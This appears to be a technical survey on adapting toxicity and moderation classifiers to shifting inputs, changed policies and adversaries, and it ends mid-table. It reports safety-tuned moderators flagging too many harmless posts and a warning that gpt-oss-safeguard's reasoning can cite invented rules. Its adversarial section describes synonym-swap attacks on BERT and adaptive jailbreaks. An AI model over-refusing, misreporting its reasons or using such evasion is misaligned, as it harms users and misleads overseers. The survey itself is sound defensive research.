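| Post | Original probability of "benign" | Probability when the post arrives | Shift after the step |
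|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 80% | 83% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 80% | 86% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 45% | 61% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 80% | 90% | 0.97 |
| 6 | 30% | 53% | 1.00 |

The answers for posts 4 and 6 change from "toxic" to "benign". If these are harmless posts that the filter flagged because of their slang, the updates have corrected two mistakes. If they are abusive, the filter now misses both. In either case, each new "benign" answer pushes the shift further in the same direction. Real learning rates are much smaller, so this would take far more than six posts, but the filter can still end up calling every post benign with near certainty. This failure, known as model collapse, meets the method's objective because the entropy of such predictions is almost zero.

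Entropy minimisation therefore helps when the predictions that drive the updates are mostly right. That is plausible for T5 on film sentences, which T5 classified with 76% accuracy without correction. On AdvCivil, where BERT was right only 30% of the time, the updates would mostly make BERT more confident in wrong answers.

With many classes, entropy minimisation can help even when the leading class is wrong for most inputs. On an object-recognition task with 12 classes, Tent lowered the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, probably because the more confident predictions, which have more influence, were right more often than the others. With two classes, a post has the most influence when the leading class has a probability of about 82%, and its influence fades towards 50% and 100%.

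### Guards against collapse

Choosing which inputs to learn from can make the updates safer. EATA skips inputs whose predictions have high entropy, and inputs too similar to ones it has already used. Xiao and Snoek cite its finding that learning from high-entropy inputs can hurt accuracy. LLM-TTA instead selects the uncertain inputs, which it rewrites. SAR, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), also moves the model towards weights where small changes have little effect on the entropy. Skipping uncertain posts would not have prevented the drift in the table, because the confident posts caused most of it.

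Another approach, used in a method called SHOT, adds a term that rewards variety across the batch:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) - H(\bar p)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average prediction for the batch. The loss is lowest when each prediction is confident and the predicted classes are equally common across the batch, so the model can no longer minimise it by giving every post the same answer. The $\bar p$ term assumes balanced classes, as batch calibration does at full strength, so on a forum where 8% of posts are toxic, it pushes the filter to flag too many.

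Niu and colleagues conclude that entropy methods are suitable when covariate shift is modest and the model is still reasonably calibrated on the new inputs. Under severe shift, or when class frequencies change, the methods can reinforce confident mistakes or collapse.

### A test on toxic comments

Singh and Ortega (2022), in *Addressing Distribution Shift at Test Time in Pre-trained Language Models*, ran the most relevant test, on toxicity filtering with DistilBERT. They built on MEMO, an image method that replaces the batch with altered copies of a single input. MEMO averages the predictions for the copies and lowers the entropy of the average:

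$$L = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid \tilde x_i)\right)$$

This loss is low only if the predictions for the copies $\tilde x_i$ are confident and agree with each other. The original MEMO adapts to each input separately. Singh and Ortega's version, MEMO-CL, keeps the changed weights for the next comment.

They made 20 copies of each comment by swapping in synonyms or paraphrasing with a language model. The full method discards copies whose predicted probability differs from the original's by more than 0.1. They trained on 269,038 comments from Civil Comments and tested on 133,782. The worst-group column shows the filter's lowest accuracy across the eight demographic groups.

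| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DistilBERT | 92.3% | 53.7% |
| Frozen, predictions averaged over copies | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| MEMO, each comment separately | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| MEMO-CL, updates kept | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| MEMO-CL, with unreliable copies discarded | +2.9 | +1.6 |

Averaging over copies with frozen weights gives more than a third of the gain. Updating the weights for one comment at a time adds half a point, and keeping the updates adds another 0.8 points. Even with the full method, accuracy for the worst-served group is only about 55%.

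The reported gains are also hard to reconcile with the paper's ratio of 1.21 corrected answers for every answer the full method spoiled. At that ratio, a net gain of 2.9 points would mean correcting about 17 of every 100 comments, but the frozen filter was wrong on fewer than 8. Singh and Ortega may have measured the ratio on other data; if not, one of the figures is wrong.

Adaptation took 10 seconds per comment on a machine with four graphics processors. Processing the test set one comment at a time would take more than two weeks, so the method is far too slow for a busy site.

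### Perturbation consistency learning

In *Test-Time Adaptation with Perturbation Consistency Learning*, Su, Ji and colleagues (2023) studied why Tent works poorly on language models. Tent keeps the network in training mode so that batch normalisation recomputes its statistics. In a transformer, this also switches on dropout, which randomly sets some internal signals to zero. Using dropout during training makes a model more robust, but at prediction time it makes the answers less accurate, and Tent then learns from those answers. In their tests on noisy questions, Tent's results improved as they lowered the dropout rate.

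Their own method, PCL, switches dropout off in the main network. It runs the small final layer twice, once on the network's output and once on a copy with some random noise and dropout. The update to the layer normalisation weights then brings the two predictions, $p$ and $p'$, closer together:

$$L = \sum_y p'(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p'(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

This is a consistency loss, which rewards answers that stay the same under small disturbances and has no term that directly rewards confidence. It doesn't rule out collapse, because a model that ignores its input is perfectly consistent.

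Su and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, to answer English questions by marking the answer in a passage. They tested it on questions with errors from speech recognition, typing and machine translation, and on two question sets in other languages, XQuAD and MLQA. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Test set | Base model, frozen | Tent | PCL | Large model, frozen | Tent | PCL |
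|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial noise | 66.64% | 65.61% | 68.44% | 65.55% | 71.08% | 71.86% |
| Natural noise | 66.25% | 65.06% | 67.40% | 64.17% | 68.57% | 69.73% |
| XQuAD | 55.59% | 53.78% | 56.91% | 63.15% | 62.27% | 63.80% |
| MLQA | 47.14% | 44.18% | 47.38% | 53.87% | 52.19% | 54.00% |
| Questions per second | 226 | 97 | 105 | 77 | 34 | 37 |

Tent made the base model worse on every set. It improved the large model by 4 to 6 points on noisy questions but made it worse in other languages. PCL never lowered accuracy, though it gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points on MLQA. Both methods cut prediction speed by more than half. For the base model, an improved training procedure called xTune helped more than PCL, averaging 62.3% over the four sets against 60.0%. xTune doesn't slow predictions, but it requires retraining.

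These figures also benefit from tuning. Su and colleagues chose the learning rate from five values, which an operator without labels can't do reliably. When the rate was too high, every method's accuracy fell quickly, and Tent's fell fastest.

The task closest to text classification in the experiments was named entity recognition, in which the model assigns a class to each word to find names of people, places and so on. No experiment classified whole texts. On texts altered by an attack, PCL raised BERT's average F-score from 65.6 to 68.5. It corrected 1,432 names and introduced errors in 985 that had been right, while Tent corrected 1,002 and introduced errors in 1,038.

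### Large language models: learning from the question

A language model that writes its answers makes a prediction for every token, so applying Tent to it means lowering the entropy of the generated text. The Tent baseline in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights using the entropy of the latest 80 tokens. Such adaptations usually work badly. A model can lower its entropy by repeating itself, because the next word of a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

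The newer methods mostly learn from the input instead. They lower the perplexity of the incoming text, so the model gets better at predicting that kind of text. They train a LoRA adapter, which consists of pairs of small matrices whose products are added to some of the model's large ones, and leave the original weights unchanged.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, give an argument for why this should improve the answers. Let $g_x$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the question $x$, and $g_y$ the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer $y$ given $x$. A small step of size $\eta$ that makes the question more probable changes the answer's log-probability by about

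$$\eta\; g_x \cdot g_y$$

This product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Hu and colleagues found that it was non-negative for 98.75% of 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs, though individual pairs can have a negative product even when the batch average does not.

A classifier needs more than this, because an update can make both the right and wrong labels more probable. The odds of the right label $r$ over the wrong label $w$ improve only if $g_x \cdot (g_r - g_w)$ is positive. Learning to predict a gaming forum's posts makes their slang more familiar to the model, but doesn't obviously teach it which posts are insulting. Hu and colleagues did not measure $g_x \cdot (g_r - g_w)$.

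Their method, TLM, learns only from questions with a perplexity above about 20, because easy questions were less useful and sometimes harmful. In the main tests, TLM updates the model's adapter on all the test questions before the model answers any of them. On questions about geography, agriculture, medicine and finance, this raised Llama 3 8B's average ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, from 17.2 to 25.4 out of 100. When the model had to answer questions as they arrived, with an update every 100 questions, the average was 20.4, so only about two fifths of the gain remained.

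The closest task to classification was LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. TLM raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.8 points for four models, with the smallest gain for Qwen2.5-7B, which already had the highest accuracy, 59.5%. Tent lowered accuracy for all four, and reduced Llama 2 13B from 39.9% to 25.7%, about chance for four options. Hu and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times lower for the reasoning tasks than for the other questions, and the paper gives no way to choose such a setting without labels.

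*You only need 4 extra tokens* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents SyTTA, a method that lowers both the perplexity of the question and the entropy of the first few tokens of the answer, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. SyTTA updates the weights in one pass over a pool of unlabelled questions from one field, then keeps them fixed while the model answers those questions. It restores the original weights when the field changes.

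With four answer tokens per question, SyTTA raised Qwen2.5-7B's average ROUGE score on specialist questions from 17.0 to 27.0. The abstract reports a gain of more than 120% on agricultural questions with four tokens, but the detailed results show at most 106% with four and more than 120% only with eight or sixteen. Tent and EATA collapsed on the Llama models. On Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, Tent reduced the average ROUGE score from 16.5 to 4.3. BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, fell only from 67.2 to 65.6, so an automatic check based on it could miss a collapse.

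*Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (Xu, Chen and Yin, 2026) adapts a model to one prompt at a time. For each prompt, the method creates a fresh LoRA adapter, takes up to five gradient steps on the prompt's text, generates the answer and discards the adapter. So few steps need a large learning rate, which can make the model much worse. With a fixed rate, Llama 3.3 70B's average loss per token on the correct answers was 2.21 before adaptation and 2.19 after one step, but 5.85 after two and 11.59 after four.

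To prevent this, they train a small network that sets the learning rate for each layer and step. The loss then fell to 1.66 after one step and stayed near that level. When the answers came from a supplied passage, Qwen3-4B's ROUGE score rose from 77.2 to 83.1. On questions with no passage, Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 27.7 to 25.1. The small network needs about 30,000 labelled examples for each combination of model and task, so the method is unsupervised only at prediction time. An operator with that many labelled texts could train a classifier directly.

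None of these three papers reports a test in which a language model classifies whole texts. Their Tent results don't show whether Tent would work for that task, because lowering the entropy over two class labels is a different procedure from lowering it over generated sentences.

Two other recent methods use related signals for other tasks. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) updates a small set of weights while the model reads a long prompt, and gained 2.9 to 4.1 points on long-context tasks with four models. *TTRL* (2025) trains a model on unlabelled mathematics problems with its own majority vote as the reward, and the trained model is more accurate than the original model's vote. For a classifier, that reward would reinforce consistent mistakes, which ordinary voting also fails to correct.

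### Resetting the weights or keeping the changes

The methods differ most in how long a change lasts.

| Method | Weights changed | How long the change lasts | Cost | Tested on classifying texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | Normalisation scales and shifts | Whole stream | One backward pass per input | No, images |
| MEMO-CL | Model weights | Whole stream | 20 copies and 10 seconds per comment | Yes, toxicity |
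| PCL | Layer normalisation | One dataset, or a whole stream | Less than half the normal speed | No, questions and names |
| TLM | LoRA adapter | One dataset | Two forward passes per question, and up to one backward pass | Multiple-choice logic only |
| SyTTA | LoRA adapter | One pool of questions | One forward pass per question, plus the backward pass and four tokens | No |
| Layer-wise adaptation | LoRA adapter | One input | Up to five forward and backward passes per input | No |

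The backward pass that computes the gradients needs more memory than an ordinary prediction because the server has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass. LoRA limits the number of weights to update, but the server still has to keep these results. TLM also worked on Llama 3 8B with its weights stored in 4 bits, which cuts memory use considerably.

If the model resets after each input, one bad update can spoil only one answer. The answer also doesn't depend on earlier inputs, so an operator can reproduce it from the recorded input and random seed. But the model has only one text to learn from. Tent can't work this way, because the entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by making the leading class certain. Methods that reset therefore use altered copies of the input or its perplexity, and they repeat the whole adaptation for every input.

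*Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) describes a reset that needs fewer resources, for language models that act in an environment such as a website. The method updates only one vector, added to the model's last layer, and sets it back to zero at the start of each task. A classifier could reset such a vector for each user or discussion thread, which would allow some learning across posts while keeping mistakes within that user's posts or that thread.

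If the model keeps its updates between inputs, it learns from many inputs and can spread the computation across them. In the toxicity test, keeping the updates scored 0.8 points higher than resetting. But when updates are kept, the predictions depend on the order of the inputs. In the six-post example, the filter labels post 4 benign with a probability of 61%. If post 4 came first, the filter would give "benign" only 45% and label the post toxic. If the filter reset after every post, it would label post 4 toxic in any position.

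Benchmarks can hide this problem. Wang and colleagues shuffled the test images and used the same order for every method, which makes the comparison fair but unrealistically easy. Forum posts come in runs, with many insults during an argument and few afterwards. Su and colleagues ran a harder test on XQuAD in which the model kept its updates as the distribution changed. Tent and EATA did worse than the frozen model. PCL still helped the base model but barely helped the large one.

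To reproduce individual decisions, the operator also needs to save a copy of the changed weights after every update. These copies are easy to store, since BERT's layer normalisation weights take about 150 kilobytes per copy. Running the filter on several servers is more awkward, because each server processes different posts and the servers' weights drift apart. The same post could then get a different answer depending on which server handled it.

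SyTTA's schedule avoids much of this, because the model answers every question in a pool with the same fixed weights, and the operator needs to save only one adapter per pool. But an answer still depends on which other questions were in the pool, and the operator has to notice when the field changes and wait for the pool to fill.

Freezing the weights does not by itself remove order effects. Zheng and colleagues avoid gradient updates because of the computation and model access they require, but their frozen model improves by learning from its earlier attempts, so its answers can still depend on what it saw before.

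Niu and colleagues advise updating as few weights as the expected shift requires, and avoiding large lasting changes when the training signal is unreliable or there is no way to roll back. An operator who keeps the original weights can easily roll back, but needs a measure other than entropy to tell when to do so, because entropy falls both when the model improves and when it collapses.

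## Supplying new definitions and examples at prediction time

When a platform redefines harassment, the incoming posts don't reveal the new rule, so methods that learn from unlabelled text can't pick it up. Rewriting the posts or voting over several predictions still applies the old definition, so someone has to supply the new one. Updating a fine-tuned BERT filter requires labelling posts under the new rules and training again, whereas a prompted model can take the new rules, or examples of them, as input along with each post.

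### A written policy with every input

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose in October 2025, in downloadable versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a text, writes out its reasoning and returns a decision. An operator changes the rules by editing the prompt. The design comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching expert judgements under a given policy.

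OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and four to six short borderline examples. The gaming forum's policy would ban mocking players for inexperience, allow swearing and blunt advice, and list "you play like it's your first day" as a violation. The guide also recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict and avoiding words such as "usually".

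OpenAI's early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) work best, though the model still gives reasonable answers with about 10,000 tokens. Real policies can be much longer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,014 words for the social network Bluesky and 26,298 for Meta. Adding more policies to one prompt also slightly reduces accuracy.

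The table shows results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the internal test, an answer counts as correct only if the model labels the text correctly under every policy in the prompt. The other two columns give F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged texts that break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking texts that the model flags). ToxicChat contains user messages to a chatbot.

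| Model | Right on all policies | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no policy training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no policy training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

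The 46.3% is compatible with much higher accuracy on each policy. If errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right 47% of the time. Training on policies added 12 to 14 points in this test but only 2.5 to 4 points on the two public sets.

None of the three tests includes a classifier trained on labelled examples of the task. OpenAI says only that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better, and that a dedicated classifier may be preferable for complex risks. The tests also don't check whether the answers change when the policy changes, so a model with a good general idea of toxicity could score well on ToxicChat without relying much on the policy.

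### Whether the answers follow the policy

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested this for images, using a benchmark in which the same picture needs different decisions under different rules. Existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow the changed rules.

Majumdar and colleagues tested how much a detailed policy helps models classify posts. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand, many with images, and gave each model 242 words of label definitions, either alone or with the reasons behind the policy, its detailed rules and exceptions, or both. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60, Gemma 4 (an open model from Google) 0.52 and GPT-5.6 0.41. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Only 2.7% of these posts broke the rules, so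 each one a model catches or misses changes its recall by about four points.

A detailed policy still leaves room for interpretation. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 to justify its decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, and it never cited half of the 177 rules in Bluesky's policy. When Gemma 4 and a Qwen model disagreed, two of the researchers judged which had decided better, and the agreement between the two researchers was only fair (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

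Models trained for safety did worse than general ones in this study. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.24 on the random posts even with the Bluesky policy in its prompt, while the general Llama 4 model scored 0.44. Shieldstral, which was trained to accept different policies, scored 0.13 because it flagged 34% of the posts. The general Mistral model scored 0.35.

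gpt-oss-safeguard has also lost its lead over general models. *AdaGuard* (2026) tested policies supplied at run time and found that Gemma-4-26B, which has no special training for moderation, had the highest F1, 88.8. *AdaGuard*'s own model, with 4 billion weights, scored 88.2, and gpt-oss-safeguard was behind both. Averaged over all tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was still slightly ahead, with 90.5 against 90.3 for the other two. An operator choosing a model now should therefore try a current general model with the policy in its prompt before a specialised one.

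### Latency and the first filter

OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as slow and compute-intensive but gives no response time. It says that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches. *LPG* (2026) reports that guardrail models that reason over a policy are three to four times slower than those that don't. *AdaGuard*'s model took 11.55 seconds per decision when it always reasoned and 7.45 seconds when it could skip the reasoning. At 7.45 seconds, a system that handles one post at a time can process about 11,600 a day. Skipping the reasoning may not reduce accuracy much. For Gemma4-E4B, a small model in the same study, reasoning corrected the verdict on about 23% of policies but made it wrong on about 17%.

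OpenAI's solution is to run small, fast classifiers first and send only the relevant texts to the reasoning model. After a definition changes, the first classifiers can miss texts that it now covers. The forum's old filter was trained to find abuse, and "you play like it's your first day" contains none of the usual signs. If the filter doesn't flag the post, the reasoning model never receives it, however well the new policy describes it. The operator has to widen the first filter whenever a new rule covers texts that the filter used to ignore.

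gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning helps a moderator review a decision, but it isn't a reliable record of why the model made it. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that differ from the supplied policy.

### Recent examples in the prompt

Examples can convey a category that is hard to define. Chuang, Uppaal and colleagues (2023) proposed keeping a buffer of recent examples for text streams that change over time, in *Evolving Domain Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Text Classification*. One version trains a model on the buffer, and the other puts the examples in a large language model's prompt without any training. The researchers report that both versions beat models without adaptation.

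In a longer version of the paper, Chuang, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain self-training, the version of the method that involves training. The buffer starts with the labelled training data. For each new period, the method trains a model on the buffer, uses it to label the new texts, and adds those texts to the buffer with their predicted labels. A fixed-size buffer drops the oldest examples, while a cumulative one keeps everything. Before each round of training, the method repeats examples of the rarer classes until all classes are equally common.

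They tested it on 5,002 tweets about COVID-19 vaccination, labelled as against vaccination or not. BERT, trained on the first six months, had a macro-F1 of 0.654, which fell to an average of 0.509 over the next 13 months. The table compares BERT with FLAN-T5-XXL, a much larger Google model, over those 13 months.

| Method | BERT | FLAN-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | – | 0.772 |
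| Trained on the first six months | 0.509 | 0.795 |
| Self-training, fixed buffer | 0.569 | 0.812 |
| Self-training, cumulative buffer | 0.611 | 0.821 |
| Trained on true labels from every period | 0.687 | 0.841 |

Self-training closes more than half of the gap between BERT and BERT trained on true labels, but FLAN-T5-XXL with only a prompt beats every version of BERT. The balancing step matters, since without it BERT scored about 0.51 with either kind of buffer. The main comparison leaves out the in-context buffer, so the paper doesn't show whether putting examples in the prompt works as well as training on them.

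A buffer like this can't teach a model a new definition, because the model labels the examples itself. If the forum bans mockery of beginners, the old filter still marks each mocking post as harmless, and the buffer fills with examples of the old rule. The vaccine tweets don't test this case, because the annotators applied one set of guidelines to the whole period, so the definition of "against" stayed the same while the topics and arguments changed. When the definition changes, people who know the new rule need to label the examples.

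### Choosing which examples to show

Majumdar and colleagues gave models ten example posts for each label that Bluesky uses, plus ten safe posts. They compared three ways of choosing the examples: at random, by how typical they were (closest to the label's average embedding), and by similarity to the incoming post. Typical examples worked best for most models. With them, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59, against 0.60 with the full written policy, and Gemma 4 scored 0.47, against 0.52 with the policy.

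Choosing the most similar examples worked much worse, because the models flagged too many posts, often as "rude". Much of this was probably due to the design, since all the similar examples came from posts that Bluesky had moderated. A harmless post was therefore presented with about 90 similar posts labelled as violations and only ten safe posts. Operators who select examples by similarity should choose from both permitted and banned posts.

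Examples also slowed Gemma 4 to about ten posts a minute, roughly 6.5 times slower than with the full policy, mainly because many of the examples contained images. Text examples would slow it less. Examples also reproduce past moderation mistakes. The researchers judged only 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be actual violations.

### Relabelling past decisions

*Case as Judge* (2026) reports the closest test to a real change of policy. Lu, Li and colleagues at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, used 50,000 of its public posts on hostility between men and women, which 20 expert moderators sorted into four risk levels. Adding exceptions to the policy changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

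Their method, CaseLaw, keeps a library of 40,000 labelled past cases outside the model. A frozen model summarises each new post into its main claim, its topic, the way it is expressed and a few sentences copied from the original, and a second frozen model turns the summary into an embedding. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases. Each case $i$ has its own threshold $\tau_i$ and votes for its label only if its similarity $s_i$ to the post is high enough:

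$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \;\#\{\, i : s_i \ge \tau_i,\; y_i = y \,\}$$

If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human moderator. Suppose five cases vote on a forum post that mocks a beginner, three for "allowed" and two for "violation", so the post stays up. If moderators then relabel two of the three "allowed" cases under the new rule, the vote becomes four to one for "violation" and the filter removes the post. No model has changed, and a moderator can look up the cases that decided the vote.

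The table shows recall averaged over the four risk levels, calculated from the results for each level. The prompted and fine-tuned models are all Qwen3.5-35B.

| Method | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy in the prompt | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Retrieved examples with the old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| CaseLaw with a relabelled library | 83.9% | 82.8% |

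Accuracy falls 11 points with either outdated examples or an outdated model, about what one would expect if the predictions stayed the same. A model that was right on 65% of posts and ignored the change would still be right on about 52%, plus a few relabelled posts where its old mistake matched the new label. The written policy loses less accuracy, but it is the least accurate method both before and after the change. For a category this subtle, a description conveyed far less than examples did.

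CaseLaw's advantage after the change comes largely from new labels. If the relabelled posts are spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's cases received a new label. Lu, Li and colleagues don't report retraining the fine-tuned model on those labels, which an operator who had them would probably try first. The method is also "training-free" only once the summarising model has been trained, which they did on 100,000 annotated posts. In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, precision on the safe posts was 85.6% with the summaries and 66.0% when the raw posts were embedded instead.

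### Describing the change to the classifier

In *Tackling Concept Shift in Text Classification using Entailment-style Modeling*, Roychowdhury, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon (2024) tried to reduce the number of new labels needed by giving the classifier its old answer. The classifier rates a product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant to a customer's search. When Amazon changed its rating guidelines, an outfit for ages three to four went from irrelevant to a substitute in a search for a two-year-old's clothes.

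The method turns classification into entailment, the task of deciding whether a statement fits a text. For example, if the old classifier rated a product irrelevant, the system adds each of four statements to the input in turn: "remained irrelevant match", "changed from irrelevant to substitute match", and the equivalent statements for exact and complement. The model scores each one, and the highest score determines the new rating. Each newly labelled example provides one true statement and three false ones for training. The method therefore needs fewer labels, but the model still has to be fine-tuned.

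The table shows macro-F1 for a multilingual BERT model, compared with ordinary further fine-tuning on the same new labels. For the news task, the researchers invented a user who first wants world and business news, and later wants sport, technology and business news.

| New labels | Search, fine-tuning | Search, entailment | News, fine-tuning | News, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old model) | 35.5 | 35.5 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
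| 10 | 24.5 | 31.2 | 24.4 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 27.2 | 34.7 | 42.7 | 83.6 |
| 1,000 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 88.3 | 93.5 |
| All | 41.9 | 44.0 | 93.5 | 96.5 |

On the real search data, 10 or 100 new labels made the model worse than leaving it alone, and 1,000 gained only 1.4 points, while the full training set of about 44,000 examples gained 8.5. The news results look much better, but that task is easy because the input includes the user's true old preference. With four equally common topics, a rule that reversed every old answer without reading the article would score 73.3. The model scored 73.1 with ten labels, which suggests that it had learned little more than that rule.

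The method did better in production, with a larger model. The guideline change had lowered the old model's macro-F1 by 8.1 points. After people relabelled a quarter of the old examples, the entailment model scored 1.6 points above the level before the change, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels stayed 4 points below it. Roychowdhury and colleagues don't give the number of labels, but it must have been very large, because not labelling the other three quarters saved millions of dollars. The method also needs one pass through the model per class, which is practical for four ratings but not for 150 kinds of request.

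### When to train a classifier instead

If people have to label examples of the new category anyway, those labels could train a classifier. Iqbal and colleagues measured how many labeled examples a classifier needs to outperform Jev, the hosted decision model, which was given only a name and a one-sentence description for each class. They trained classifiers on between 100 and 5,000 examples, and on the full training sets, and looked for the smallest number at which the 95% interval for the classifier's macro-F1 minus Jev's was entirely above zero.

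They trained a classifier based on word counts, a QLoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B (an open language model with 4 billion weights), and DeBERTa-v3-large. QLoRA stores the main model in 4-bit precision and trains a small LoRA adapter, which can be done on one ordinary graphics card. The table shows the range in which each classifier overtakes Jev.

| Task | Classes | DeBERTa | Word counts | QLoRA adapter |
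|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 100–250 | 500–1,000 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | Never | 100 or fewer |
| Question types | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | Never | 500–2,500 |
| Assistant requests (HWU64) | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | Never | 500–2,500 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | 150 | Not clearly, even with 14,939 | Never | 500–2,500, marginally |

A moderation task with a few classes needs few labels. At one minute per post, 250 labels take about four hours. Jev did badly on hate speech, though, so it was an easy baseline on that task. OpenAI's figure of "tens of thousands" of labels is for classifiers that beat a reasoning model on its own policies, which is harder.

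The decision model has an advantage on tasks with many classes. With 100 labelled examples, DeBERTa is 76 points behind Jev on CLINC150, partly because 50 of the 150 classes have no training example. The adapter is only 2.6 points behind, since the underlying language model can already use the class descriptions. Jev also makes few mistakes on CLINC150, which leaves little room for improvement.

The adapter's lead over Jev on CLINC150 is doubtful. With 2,500 labels it is 0.4 points ahead, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.8, but Iqbal and colleagues used another 2,994 labelled examples to choose the best version of each classifier. When they held back a fifth of the 2,500 labels for this choice instead, the adapter finished 0.2 points behind Jev, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. DeBERTa's ranges stayed the same under this stricter procedure.

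The assistant requests were easier than in real use, because every system chose only within the correct group of options. Jev also received no detailed policy or labelled examples. Either might have raised its scores, in which case the classifiers would have needed more labels to overtake it.

How often the definition changes also matters. After each revision, the operator of a trained classifier has to find and relabel the affected examples, then train again. At Xiaohongshu, one revision changed a fifth of the labels. A forum that rewrites its rules every month would spend much of its time relabelling, whereas an edited prompt applies from the next post. If a forum's rules have settled, it can collect a few hundred labels and train an adapter, which is also likely to be cheaper to run than a model that reasons through the policy for every post.

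## Inputs from an adversary: repairing text and learning from flagged prompts

Spammers and abusive commenters change their wording to get past a classifier, and each change depends on how the classifier responded to the last one. The operator may discover these changes late or never, unlike policy changes, which the operator makes.

### A source that reacts to the defence

Under ordinary covariate shift, people would write the same texts whatever classifier the operator used. Film reviewers don't change their style because a sentiment classifier mislabels their reviews. If the gaming forum puts a rewriter in front of its toxicity filter, most players post as before, but a determined abuser tries new wordings until one gets through, so accuracy on last month's posts is a poor guide to accuracy on next month's.

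*MaskPure* (2024) gives a strict definition of robustness. A classifier $f$ that labels a text $x$ correctly as $y$ is robust to $d$ changes if

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ that differs from } x \text{ in at most } d \text{ words}$$

Nobody can check every $x'$. If each word has ten synonyms, a 53-word news item has about 23 million versions with three words swapped. Researchers therefore run an automatic attack, like the one that produced the altered comments in AdvCivil.

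A repair step $D$ in front of the classifier changes the requirement to $f(D(x')) = y$, so the attack should search for versions that still fool the classifier after the repair, which makes the test adaptive. In a static test, researchers collect texts that fool the bare classifier and count how many the repair step corrects. AdvCivil is a static test set. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that defences with strong results on fixed benchmarks have failed once the attacker could adapt.

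### ATINTER: a rewriter trained to undo attacks

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a T5 model to reverse attacks before a frozen classifier reads the text. They first ran TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, against a BERT classifier on its own training texts. The attack changes a text step by step, from $x$ to $\hat x_1$ and on to $\hat x_k$, and each step lowers the probability of the correct label. The rewriter $T$ learns to restore the original from every intermediate version and to leave unaltered texts alone:

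$$T(\hat x_i) = x \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k, \qquad T(x) = x$$

The classifier's weights don't change, but the operator has to train a second model, with 220 million weights, on attacked copies of the labelled training data.

The researchers tested the rewriter, ATINTER, on two sets of film-review sentences (SST-2 and MR), on AG News, and on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used five attacks, four of which were not used to train ATINTER. The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts and the share of texts on which the attack failed. The averages over the five attacks are calculated from the results for each attack.

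| Dataset | Unaltered, BERT alone | With ATINTER | TextFooler failed, BERT alone | With ATINTER | Five attacks, BERT alone | With ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
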